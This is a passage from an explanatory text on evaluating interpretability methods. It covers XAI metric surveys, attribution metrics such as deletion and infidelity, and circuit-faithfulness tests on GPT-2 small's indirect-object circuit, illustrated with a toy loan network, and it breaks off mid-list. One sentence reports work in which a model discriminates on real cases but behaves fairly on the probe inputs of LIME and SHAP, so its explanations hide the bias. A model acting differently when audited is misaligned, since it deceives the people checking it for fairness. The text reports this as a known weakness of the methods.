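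Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by who takes part. An application-grounded evaluation involves experts doing their real job, such as loan officers who use explanations while deciding on applications. A human-grounded evaluation is a user study with a simpler task, as in the apartment experiments. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people, and the researcher instead calculates a score meant to approximate the quality of the explanation.

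The levels are a reasonable guide to an evaluation's cost and to how much it reveals about usefulness, but they don't indicate whether it tests a causal claim. Counting the inputs that an explanation mentions and ablating a unit to measure the change in the output are both functionally grounded, but only the ablation tests a causal claim. An application-grounded study could show that loan officers work faster with an explanation that is wrong about the network.

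*Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* uses a simpler division into metrics with and without human subjects. In one of the human tests, people judge which of two models will work better on new data. In one study, people who saw LIME's explanations picked the better model 89% of the time, even though the other model had scored higher on the usual accuracy test. In another, 54 online workers rated the reliability of two image classifiers from their explanations and preferred the one that experts knew to be more reliable. These results are useful because the researchers already knew the right answer and could check people's judgements against it. The survey also lists asking people which of two explanations is better, a question with no right answer to check against.

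Räuker and colleagues thought evaluations should measure how well an interpretability method helps people do useful things with a model. The weakest kind of evaluation, in their view, is to look at a picture of what excites a neuron and say what it resembles. A better one is to test a prediction, such as that the neuron will respond more strongly to new images of dogs than to other images. An even better one is to use the explanation for something practical, such as editing a network to change its behaviour predictably. They complained that many papers showed only their best cases, often from toy models, and argued that researchers should also explain neurons or tasks picked at random.

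### What eleven surveys found

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) reviews eleven surveys of metrics for explainable AI (XAI), published between 2021 and 2025, and separates properties from metrics. A property is a quality that an explanation might have, such as fidelity, and a metric is a procedure that measures it as a number. Several metrics can be designed to measure the same property and still give conflicting results.

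Gipiškis and Kurasova report that Nauta and colleagues (2023) reviewed 29 quantitative evaluation methods under 12 properties and argued that no single score could capture explainability. Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications and merged metrics with similar functions into 41 groups, which they then categorised along three dimensions. Readers can use such groups to look for an older equivalent of an unfamiliar metric.

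Gipiškis and Kurasova found three main problems across the surveys:

- Names are inconsistent. One survey identified close to a hundred metrics and found papers that used the same name for different calculations, as well as papers that measured the same property under different names.
- Researchers rely heavily on functionally-grounded tests, and run too few with users or with experts in real settings.
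- Some metrics have no published code. One survey checked for implementations and found that many of the metrics it covered existed only as definitions.

The surveys also note that researchers seldom say which property a new metric is meant to measure, test how sensitive it is, or discuss what to do when two metrics disagree.

The review gives no percentages for these problems, so it is evidence that several groups of reviewers noticed them, but it doesn't measure how common they are. The finding about user tests is the least secure, because one of the eleven surveys, from 2021, reported that tests of how well people and AI perform a task together dominated the literature it covered. Different surveys collect different papers, and a survey that includes research on human-computer interaction will contain more tests with users.

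Gipiškis and Kurasova propose that everyone who publishes a new metric fill in a standard card. The card covers the target property, the level of evaluation, the assumptions, any code, known failures and conflicts with other metrics. It also covers how a method could get a good score without improving the property, which few papers discuss.

The template's example card describes Deletion AUC, a metric that hides the features an explanation ranks highest, one after another, and records the model's confidence. AUC is the area under the resulting curve. If the explanation is good, confidence should fall quickly, which makes the area small. But the card describes a successful score as "high" and an unfairly bad one as "artificially low". Either the card uses a reversed scale that it doesn't specify, or it has the direction backwards. The template has no field for whether higher or lower scores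 are better, and it should have one.

### One property, several names

Gipiškis and Kurasova acknowledge that their card doesn't settle whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same thing as "fidelity" in another. The table matches the surveys' names for the same or closely related properties, and gives the kind of claim that a test of each property can support.

| Property | Other names | What a test measures | Kind of claim |
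|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Fidelity; comprehensiveness, for some tests on text | How the output changes when the tester hides the features ranked highest | Causal |
| Faithfulness of an imitation | Fidelity | How often a simpler model gives the same output on recorded cases | Association |
| Size | Sparsity, simplicity | How many features or rules the explanation contains | Size |
| Stability | Consistency | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations | Form |
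| Clarity | Explicitness | Whether people find the explanation easy to understand | Appeal |
| Agreement with intuition | Match with human explanations | Whether people would have given the same reasons | Appeal |
| Simulatability | Forward prediction, forward simulation | Whether people can predict the output | Causal only if the tester changes the inputs |

The two fidelity rows are the most likely to mislead. The postcode rule has a fidelity of 90% as an imitation of the loan network, but hiding B never changes the network's output.

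The reverse problem, using one name for several properties, is just as common. Mueller and colleagues report that some researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how well a circuit reproduces everything the model does, including its mistakes, while others use it to mean whether the circuit contains the components that make the model do well. A component that makes the model's answers worse belongs in a faithful circuit only in the first sense. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* lists "interpretability" as a property of counterfactual explanations, meaning closeness to the training data. The same survey describes ablation as computationally demanding and impractical, but it uses the term for removing a component and retraining the model. Ablation without retraining takes much less computation.

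### Which metrics test a causal claim?

Mueller and colleagues list five metrics for circuits. Three are faithfulness, completeness (whether the circuit includes every relevant component) and minimality (whether it leaves out superfluous ones). Measuring these normally requires running the network with some components removed or replaced, so they test causal claims. The fourth, generalisation, is whether the circuit still works on data unlike those used to find it. The fifth, interpretability, is how easily people understand the circuit, and a wrong circuit could score well on it.

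Metrics for counterfactual explanations are more mixed. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* lists several, including the number of features changed, closeness to the original case, closeness to the training data, and how long it takes to find an explanation. The table compares three suggestions for a rejected applicant with A = 0 and B = 0.

| Suggested change | Would the network approve her? | Features changed | Share of applicants with the resulting combination |
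|---|---|---|---|
| Get a steady income | Yes | 1 | 5% |
| Move to the other postcode group | No | 1 | 5% |
| Do both | Yes | 2 | 45% |

Only the column about approval tests a causal claim. The useless suggestion to move changes as many features as the correct one, so it scores equally well on that metric. If closeness to the training data means how common the resulting combination is, the suggestion to do both scores best, even though moving house wouldn't help her. The survey requires a counterfactual to produce the desired output, and this rules out the suggestion only to move. But its only metric that penalises an irrelevant change is the number of features changed.

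One of its tests comes closer. It assumes that a user knows only the original case and the counterfactual, and has a simple program predict the model's other decisions by copying the answer for whichever known case is more similar. Given the original applicant and the suggestion about income, the program is right about all four kinds of applicant. Given the original applicant and the suggestion to do both, it has to guess about applicants with A ≠ B, because they are equally similar to both known cases. The suggestion about income therefore scores higher on this test, although the suggestion to do both scores higher on closeness to the training data.

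The survey reports that causal explanations are hard to evaluate because no dataset contains the true counterfactuals or the true effects of a model's components. This is a serious obstacle for causes in the world but a smaller one for causes in a model, because researchers can make the change an explanation suggests and run the model again.

Researchers can also create a known answer by planting flaws in networks, then score interpretability methods by how well they help people find the flaws. Räuker and colleagues supported this proposal. In the loan network, an engineer could change the output equation to y := max(h1, h2, h3). The bank would then also approve people without a steady income if they lived in the first group of postcodes. Only 5% of decisions would change, so the explanation "the bank approves people with a steady income" would still match 95% of them. The explanation would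 be just as short, and people would probably find it just as convincing.

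## Measuring explanations of single predictions

An attribution gives each input feature a score, φ₁ to φ_d, for its part in one output f(x). For the loan applicant with A = 1 and B = 1, a correct attribution might score income 1 and postcode 0, while a mistaken one might reverse those scores. The two are equally short and easy to read. Researchers have proposed many formulas for scoring attributions, but only some of them distinguish these two.

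### Removing inputs

The deletion metric replaces the features one after another, starting with the highest-scoring one, and adds up the model's outputs along the way. Insertion starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order. In the definitions that Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, use, with i running from 1 to d,

deletion = Σᵢ f(x with its top i features replaced),

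insertion = Σᵢ f(x with all but its top i features replaced).

If an attribution ranks the important features first, the model's output falls quickly when features are deleted in that order and rises quickly when they are inserted in that order. A good attribution therefore has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Two related metrics use a single cut-off, k, instead of every step. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, describe them in words that amount to

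comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without its top k features),

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only its top k features).

High comprehensiveness means that removing the top features lowers the output a lot. Low sufficiency means that the top features alone are almost enough to produce the output, so a lower sufficiency score is better, despite the name.

All four metrics rely on interventions on the input, such as do(A := 0).

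### Predicting the size of an effect

Deletion uses only the order of the scores. Infidelity also tests their size, by comparing the effect that the attribution predicts with the effect that the model shows:

infidelity = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

Here, I is a change the tester subtracts from the input, I·φ is the sum of each feature's change times its score, and E is an average over the changes the tester tries. Infidelity is zero when every prediction is exact and rises as the errors grow. Of the metrics in this section, it is the closest to Gall's gloss about predicting what happens when you change the input.

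Infidelity, like the agreement condition of Madsen and colleagues, depends on which changes the tester tries. If an attribution gives income and postcode 0.5 each, its infidelity is 0 when she always lowers both inputs by 1 together, but 0.25 when she lowers one at a time.

### Stability and size

Max-sensitivity measures how much the attribution can change when the input changes slightly:

max-sensitivity = the largest ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ for any x′ within a distance r of x.

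Average sensitivity uses the mean change instead of the maximum. Low values mean that explanations are stable, but not necessarily correct. For example, an attribution that gives the postcode as the reason for every decision has a max-sensitivity of 0. High values can be a warning, since Sarpong and Commey describe attacks in which a nearly invisible change to an image greatly changes the attribution but barely changes the prediction. High values can also be appropriate if the model behaves very differently on the two inputs.

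The simplest measure of size is the number of non-zero scores. Entropy also takes account of how evenly the credit is spread:

entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total, ignoring signs. It is 0 when one feature has all the credit and ln d when all d features have equal shares. For simple models that imitate a complex one, the usual counts are non-zero coefficients in a linear model and nodes in a tree. Low values mean there is less to read. The rules "approve if income is steady" and "approve if B = 1" both make trees with three nodes, one for the question and two for the outcomes.

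Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, propose a measure of size that also involves the model. The effective complexity of an attribution is the smallest k for which

E[loss when the top k features stay fixed and the others vary] < ε,

where the loss measures how far the output moves and ε is a tolerance. Low values mean that a reader can safely ignore most of the features.

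The table shows the scores of the two attributions for the approved applicant. The replacement value is 0, k = 1, and each attribution is assumed to be the same for every applicant. For infidelity, the tester lowers income, postcode or both, each equally often. For effective complexity, she varies each input independently, with a small tolerance.

| Metric | Better score | Income 1, postcode 0 | Income 0, postcode 1 |
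|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Low | 0 | 1 |
| Insertion | High | 2 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness | High | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | Low | 0 | 1 |
| Infidelity | Low | 0 | 0.67 |
| Max-sensitivity | Low | 0 | 0 |
| Non-zero scores | Low | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy | Low | 0 | 0 |
| Effective complexity | Low | 1 | 2 |

The metrics that tie never run the model to check the explanation.

A score computed by running the model can be higher for a worse explanation. LIME reports R², which measures how well its linear model fits the original model's outputs. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tested LIME on a decision tree that identifies which of 12 copyists wrote a piece of a medieval Bible. They knew the tree's rules, so they could check LIME's explanation of one prediction against them. With the original features, LIME ranked the right ones at the top, and its average R² was 0.13. When they set three randomly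 chosen features to an absurd value, LIME got the direction of some of the evidence wrong, but the average R² rose to 0.39. This result covers only one prediction from one tree.

### The replacement value

A refused applicant with A = 0 and B = 0 already has the replacement values used in the table. Replacing her income or postcode by 0 changes nothing, so deletion and insertion give both attributions the same score, even though the bank refused her because of her income. Replacing A by 1 would show this, because the bank would then approve her. But the same replacement shows nothing about an applicant who already has A = 1, so no fixed value works for every applicant.

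The tester could instead draw replacement values at random from the bank's records. If she draws A from all applicants, the approved applicant's chance of approval falls from 1 to 0.5. If she draws A only from applicants with the same postcode, the chance falls to 0.9, because 90% of those applicants have a steady income.

This choice affects attributions as well as metrics. SHAP, a popular method, estimates Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the expected output when that feature is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features can be revealed one at a time. Drawing unknown features from all applicants gives income a value of 0.5 and postcode 0. Drawing them from applicants who share the known features gives income 0.3 and postcode 0.2, because learning the postcode raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9 if income is still unknown. The network never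 uses the postcode, so this 0.2 reflects an association among applicants. Sarpong and Commey conclude that reporting a Shapley value without saying how missing features were treated leaves unspecified what was measured.

Picard and colleagues studied how the replacement value affects the metrics. Their simplest case is a linear model, such as f = 3p + q. With p = 2 and q = 4, the output is 10. If deletion replaces features by 0, removing p first gives outputs of 4 and 0, for a score of 4, and removing q first gives 6 and 0, for a score of 6. A lower score is better, so the best attribution ranks p first. If deletion instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, starting with p gives average outputs of 11.5 and 12, and starting with q gives 10.5 and 12, so the best attribution ranks q first.

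In general, replacing features with zero favors methods that rank them by weight times value. In a linear model, these include integrated gradients, which adds up the model's derivatives along a path from a reference input to the real one. With positive noise instead of zeros, the best methods rank features by weight alone, from smallest to largest, because adding noise to a feature with a large positive weight raises the output, and a lower deletion score is better. Picard and colleagues conclude that the reverse order is best, but they are right that the best attribution depends on the replacement, even for a linear model.

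They also tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a network that classifies photographs, using over 2,000 images from ImageNet. Across the study they used 11 kinds of replacement, including random noise, a single value such as zero or the mean, shuffling part of the image, and preserving only some of its spatial frequencies. The ranking of methods by deletion changed so much with the replacement that someone could choose a replacement to favour a particular method. A vision transformer, a different type of image network, gave similarly unstable results.

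Rankings by insertion were much steadier on ResNet50, but this doesn't necessarily make them reliable, because about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike those the network had been trained on. A method can score well by quickly producing a picture that the network recognises, whatever replacement the tester starts from. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to make rankings more stable. When Picard and colleagues tried this with 10 replacements and 12 attribution methods, the rankings still depended on the replacement.

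### Unnatural inputs

If a tester greys out part of an image, the result is unlike anything in the training data, so a fall in the output could come from the missing content or from the strangeness of the picture. Picard and colleagues found that, among the standard replacements, those that removed more information also produced less natural images. Many images made entirely of replacement values still led the network to predict some class confidently, so they weren't neutral inputs.

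They propose generating a separate replacement image for each network, chosen so that the activations feeding its last layer are as close to zero as possible. This gave a better trade-off on their measures. The method assumes that zero activation means no information, which isn't true of every network. In the loan network, h1 = h2 = h3 = 0 means the applicant has no steady income and lives in the second group of postcodes.

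Unnatural inputs also make deception possible. Sarpong and Commey describe work in which a model discriminates on real cases but not on the unnatural inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations make it look fair.

One remedy is to have a generative model fill the gap with something plausible. Picard and colleagues give an example where this fails. A network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, and when the tester deletes the snow, the generative model paints in more snow. The image looks natural but still contains the cause of the prediction. Replacing an applicant's income with one drawn from applicants in the same postcode has a similar drawback, since it makes removing income seem to have almost no effect.

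Another remedy is retraining. In the ROAR test ("remove and retrain"), a researcher removes the top-ranked features throughout the data, trains a new model, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removals. A larger drop in accuracy is evidence for the attribution. Because the new model was trained on data with features removed, such inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, although it requires a lot of computation.

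However, the retrained model may work differently from the one the attribution describes. Suppose the bank's recorded decisions always followed income. A network retrained without income can use the postcode instead and be right for 90% of applicants, a drop of only 10 points. In the original network, setting A to 0 for everyone would make half the decisions wrong. If income and postcode had always matched in the data, retraining without income would not reduce accuracy, even though the original network depended on income for every decision. ROAR is a good test of whether the data contain a substitute for the missing features, but a researcher has to intervene on the original model to get evidence about what it uses.

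### A comparison on tabular data

Metrics can give conflicting results for the same explanations, and some give better scores to methods that resemble them. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP (a version of SHAP that works with any model) and feature ablation. Feature ablation replaces each feature with its average and uses the change in output as the feature's score. They trained logistic regression and two models that combine many decision trees on each of 32 datasets. They then explained up to five cases per class that all three models got right, and up to five that all three got wrong.

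Pereira and colleagues grouped their results by model accuracy. One metric, the faithfulness estimate, compares a method's feature scores with the changes in output when the tester alters the features, and runs from −1 to 1. The group averages were between 0.79 and 0.99 for feature ablation, between 0.21 and 0.57 for Kernel SHAP, and between −0.10 and 0.50 for LIME. (The published table reverses the signs so that low values are better.) They suggest that feature ablation did so well because it calculates its scores in much the same way as the metric tests them. If so, the high values are weak evidence that the explanations would predict other kinds of change.

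On selectivity, which is essentially the deletion metric applied to tabular data, the methods' average scores were within a few hundredths of each other in most groups. Someone choosing between the methods would therefore see a large difference on one faithfulness metric and almost none on another.

The results for stability are also mixed. Pereira and colleagues describe LIME as generally the most stable method. It had the lowest average max-sensitivity in all 20 groups, but it had the lowest score for average sensitivity in only ten, and feature ablation had the lowest in the other ten. In a few groups, LIME's average score was lower for max-sensitivity, which measures the largest change, than for average sensitivity. This would be impossible if both metrics had used the same altered inputs, so small differences between these scores probably mean little.

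Entropy rose with the number of features in the dataset (correlation 0.71). Some of this rise is built into the formula, because the highest possible entropy with d features is ln d. That maximum is about 1.4 with 4 features and about 7.5 with 1,776, the smallest and largest numbers in the study. Dividing entropy by ln d would make the datasets easier to compare.

Pereira and colleagues found little connection between a model's accuracy and the quality of its explanations, and suggest that the dataset's complexity matters more. That is plausible, but the datasets differed in many ways at once, so the comparison can't establish that complexity is the reason.

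### An impossibility result

Even an attribution calculated without error may not answer the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed by up to δ. For example, would a higher income raise her score or lower it? Their theorem has five premises:

1. The attribution is complete. Its scores add up to the difference between this output and the average output on some baseline inputs, Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].
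2. It is linear. If a model simply adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it.
3. The feature can vary continuously, and some baseline inputs lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
4. The possible models include ones with any behaviour the user might be testing for inside that range, combined with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.
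5. The user sees only the attribution.

SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the first two premises. The theorem is about a user who has to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. Her sensitivity is the chance that she detects a behaviour when it is present, and her specificity is the chance that she doesn't report it when it is absent. Both are for the worst case among the possible models. Whatever rule she uses,

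specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 50% on both, so the attribution gives her no guaranteed advantage.

For example, two models score applicants by monthly income alone, in thousands of dollars. The applicant earns 5, and the baseline income is 0.

| Income | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model U | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Score from model D | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

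Straight lines connect the points. Completeness gives income an attribution of 3 − 1 = 2 in both models, but earning slightly more raises the applicant's score in model U and lowers it in model D. The general proof works the same way. For any model and any chosen attribution, there is another model that behaves the same near the applicant but whose behaviour farther away gives the feature that attribution.

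A score of zero is also not enough to conclude that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. The theorem shows that the Shapley values alone couldn't establish this conclusion, though it doesn't show that the conclusion was wrong.

The theorem doesn't cover every attribution method. For example, the derivative of the output with respect to income is 1 in model U and −1 in model D, which correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change. The derivative can be badly wrong about larger changes. For the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), an example from Sarpong and Commey, the derivative at x = 1 is only about 0.03, but lowering x to 0 reduces the output by 0.99. The theorem also doesn't cover the loan network, because the network's inputs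 have only two values.

The worst case among all possible models may be unlike the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and methods based on derivatives did much better on some tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to random guessing, but each feature was a single pixel, which few users would ask about.

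*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a paper on neural networks that produce their own attributions, treats Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as the unsurprising claim that a linear summary can't capture a highly non-linear model. This understates the result, since models U and D have only one bend each. The paper's own theorem concerns very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it proposes giving scores to groups. This can help with units such as h1 and h2 in the loan network, which matter only together for an approved applicant. No pair of separate scores can predict by addition the effects of switching off either or both, but a single score for the group can record the joint effect. But Bilodeau and colleagues also extend their theorem to changes in groups of features, so grouping alone doesn't make a complete and linear method reliable.

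Their own remedy is to drop the summary and query the model. To find out whether the output is sensitive to a feature, the user changes the feature many times and looks at the results. If L limits how steeply the output can change, and she wants to detect effects of at least ε, then n random trials on one feature give a specificity of 1 and

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials are enough for a sensitivity of 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and ten features take roughly 20,000 trials for a sensitivity above 90%. For a question about one or two features, though, trying the change takes few trials and gives a direct answer.

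### What a study should report

Sarpong and Commey interpret the theorem more broadly than its proof allows, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. They don't need this claim to explain disagreement, which they trace to choices about what a missing feature means, which reference input to compare with, which path to follow between the reference and the actual input, how to alter inputs, and how to pass credit back through a network. Methods that differ in these choices measure different things, so their results can differ.

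They propose that every study using attributions report ten items:

1. the model, its training and the exact output under study;
2. what counts as a feature, and any processing of the scores for display;
3. the baseline or reference inputs;
4. how the method treats missing features or alters inputs;
5. the path or sampling scheme;
6. which mathematical properties, such as completeness, the method satisfies;
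7. the number of samples, random seeds and approximation error;
8. the result of a sanity check, such as whether the attribution changes when the network's weights are random;
9. at least one metric of faithfulness and one of stability;
10. known failures that might apply.

Sarpong and Commey offer their list of what to report as a proposal, not an agreed standard. One of their examples is a credit model with 14 features. The report would state that 1,000 training records served as the reference, that infidelity was 0.012 under a given amount of noise, and that income and debt-to-income ratio had a correlation of 0.71, which complicates the scores of those two features.

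The ten-item list has two gaps. It omits which change to the input the reader wants to predict, though the work of Bilodeau and colleagues suggests that this should come first. It also includes the attribution's baseline but doesn't explicitly include the replacement value that the metric uses. The image example gives an insertion score of 0.74 without specifying the starting image, which readers need to know to interpret the score.

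## Measuring what parts of a network do

Correctly attributing an approval to the applicant's income does not show which hidden units carried the influence of income to the decision. To find out, a researcher can overwrite a component's activation while the network runs and measure how much the output changes. The strength of the resulting causal claim depends on what she overwrites, what she replaces it with and how she measures the output.

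### Setting up an experiment

Much of the research on language models uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". To test whether a component helps with this, a researcher makes four choices:

1. A pair of inputs. The clean input produces the behaviour. The corrupted input is similar but lacks the information she wants to trace. Here it could be the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name appears twice.
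2. An output measure, m. The usual one is the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". It is positive when the model prefers the right answer.
3. A component. This can be a node, such as a layer, an attention head or a single unit. It can also be an edge, the connection that carries one component's output to another.
4. A replacement. She can set the activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, or use the activation from a run with random noise added to the input. In activation patching, she copies the activation from her other input.

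Replacing an activation with zero or noise can push a network far from its usual activations, and zero is an arbitrary value. Averages and patches stay closer to the usual activations and remove information more selectively. For example, suppose a head's activation encodes both that a name should come next and which name it should be. Replacing that activation with its average over sentences with other names removes the specific name but keeps the information that a name should come next.

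The output measure needs its own check. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls a later estimate towards it. Before looking for components, the researchers confirmed that their measure tracked anchoring in the model's behaviour. Without this check, they might have found the components responsible for something else.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

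Write x for the clean input, x′ for the corrupted one, and z(x) for the activation of component z on input x. Three differences then separate the influence that passes through z from the influence that goes around it:

total effect = m(x) − m(x′)

indirect effect = m(x) − m(x | do(z := z(x′)))

direct effect = m(x) − m(x′ | do(z := z(x)))

The researcher measures the total effect by changing the whole input. She measures the indirect effect by keeping the clean input and changing only z. She measures the direct effect by changing the input but holding z at its clean value, so any change in the output must come through paths that bypass z. Mueller and colleagues describe the indirect effect as one of the most common measures of a component's importance.

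In the loan network, suppose the clean applicant has a steady income, the corrupted applicant does not, and both have the same postcode. The total effect on y is 1. The indirect effect through h1 is 0, because h2 is still 1. The direct effect is also 0, because holding h1 at 1 is enough for approval. The direct and indirect effects therefore add up to 0, not to the total effect. If h1 and h2 are treated as one component, the indirect effect is 1 and the direct effect is 0, as they should be if all the influence of income passes through the pair.

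An effect is direct only with respect to some set of intermediate steps. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of an attention head on the output that does not pass through other attention heads. Their method, path patching, sends the head's corrupted activation only along routes that avoid other heads, while the other heads still receive the clean activation. They used it to work backwards from a model's output, one group of heads at a time.

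### Restoring and corrupting

If a researcher corrupts a component during a run on the clean input and the right answer disappears, the component was necessary for that answer. If she restores the component's clean activation during a run on the corrupted input and the right answer returns, the component was sufficient for it. Both conclusions apply only to this pair of inputs, with the rest of the network as it was.

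She can also change everything except the components she is interested in. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, set out the four combinations. The table applies them to two possible circuits in the loan network. The clean activations come from an approved applicant, and the corrupted ones come from an applicant without a steady income.

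| Experiment | Result if the circuit passes | y for {h1} | y for {h1, h2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input, corrupt the circuit | 0 (necessary) | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted input, restore the circuit | 1 (sufficient) | 1 | 1 |
| Clean input, corrupt everything else | 1 (sufficient) | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted input, restore everything else | 0 (necessary) | 1 | 0 |

The circuit {h1} passes both sufficiency tests and fails both necessity tests. A paper that reported only restoration experiments could describe h1 as the unit that gets people approved, and one that reported only corruption experiments could describe it as irrelevant.

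In larger networks, the two tests of sufficiency can also disagree. Miller and colleagues point out that when a researcher restores a circuit during a corrupted run, the clean information can leak out through connections outside the circuit. Corrupting everything else during a clean run is the stricter test, because the information can then travel only through the circuit.

### Scoring a circuit

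The usual score for a circuit is its normalised faithfulness,

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m(M) is the output measure for the full model, m(C) is the measure with everything outside the circuit C ablated, and m(∅) is the measure with everything ablated. A circuit that works as well as the full model scores 1, and one that works no better than an empty circuit scores 0.

If ablation sets units to zero, then m(M) = 1 and m(∅) = 0 for a loan applicant with A = 1. Removing h1 or h2 alone does not change y, but removing both changes it from 1 to 0. The circuit {h1} therefore scores (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1, although it leaves out h2, which has the same function as h1.

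To catch problems like this, Wang and colleagues also checked whether their circuit was complete, with nothing relevant missing, and minimal, with nothing irrelevant included. To test completeness, a researcher can remove the same components from the circuit and from the full model and compare the results. Removing h1 leaves the circuit {h1} empty, so it gives y = 0, but the full network still gives y = 1, so the circuit is incomplete.

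Testing minimality by removing one component at a time would give the wrong result here. Neither h1 nor h2 would seem to matter to the circuit {h1, h2}, because the other would remain. A better test is to check whether removing a component changes the decision after some of the others have been removed. Once h2 is removed, removing h1 changes the decision, so h1 belongs in the circuit. The same reasoning applies to h2.

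| Circuit | Faithfulness | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| {h3} | 0 | No | No |
| {h1} | 1 | No | Yes |
| {h1, h2} | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| {h1, h2, h3} | 1 | Yes | No |

Papers report faithfulness more often than any other score, but it can't distinguish between the last three rows. Completeness takes more computation to test, because each additional component in the circuit doubles the number of sets of components that a researcher could remove.

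### The circuit for the missing name

The best-known circuit in a language model is one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The circuit completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

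A simple algorithm solves the task. It lists the names, drops the one that appears twice, and outputs the other. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups that roughly follows these steps. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) make later heads attend less to both mentions of him. Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

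Wang and colleagues found the name movers by patching each head's direct path to the output. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Corrupting three of them lowered the logit difference, so they checked separately whether these heads copy names. They took the model's internal vector for a name, calculated what the head would write to the output if it attended only to that name, and recorded how often the name was among the five most likely tokens. This happened more than 95% of the time for each of the three heads, and less than 20% of the time for an average head. Corrupting two other heads raised the logit difference, and these heads lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that these negative name movers help the model to hedge.

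By their measure, the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. They reported that it clearly improved on a simpler faithful circuit but failed their hardest tests. They studied only attention heads, not the other layers of units (called MLPs), so the circuit is not a complete path from input to output. The circuit was an impressive result in 2022, and later researchers used it as a standard test case, but it covers only how one small model handles 15 sentence templates.

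### Backup components

Some heads in the circuit do almost nothing until a researcher knocks out others. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, other heads, which they called backup name-mover heads, began to copy the right name to the output instead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that McGrath and colleagues (2023) named this kind of compensation the hydra effect, and treats it as a case of overdetermination, in which several pathways are each enough to produce the same behaviour.

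A backup component is harder to notice than a plain duplicate like h2, which is active for every approved applicant. Suppose an engineer changes the loan network's equation for h2 to h2 := A − h1. On ordinary runs h1 = A, so h2 is always 0 and looks like a dead unit to a researcher who only records activations. If the researcher sets h1 to 0 for an approved applicant, h2 becomes 1 and the bank still approves the applicant. The experiment seems to show that h1 does nothing, although h1 was the only reason for the approval on the ordinary run.

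The researcher can detect this by holding h2 at its ordinary value of 0 while she sets h1 to 0. The decision then changes, so h1 has a direct effect of 1 on the output, which h2's response normally cancels. Path patching similarly prevents other heads from reacting, which helps explain how Wang and colleagues found the name movers despite their backups. Holding h2 fixed doesn't help with the original loan network, where h2 is already 1, so the researcher still has to remove both units together there.

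Like attention heads, MLPs can be redundant. Wang and colleagues could knock out any single MLP after the first without much damage to performance on the task, but when they knocked out all of them, GPT-2 small could no longer do it. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Redundancy also causes a problem for automatic searches that remove components one by one, because the result can depend on the order in which they test components. Such a search discards whichever of h1 and h2 it tests first and keeps the other, and either resulting circuit scores 1.

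### How much depends on the method

Miller and colleagues tested how much a circuit's faithfulness score depends on how a researcher measures it. They list six choices: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes or edges, what to replace the ablated activations with, which positions in the sentence to change, whether to destroy the clean information or restore it, and whether to do this to the circuit or to the rest of the model. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

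For the IOI circuit, the 87% came from replacing nodes with averages, separately for each position in the sentence. Other reasonable combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The main differences were these:

- Ablating edges gave much higher scores than ablating nodes.
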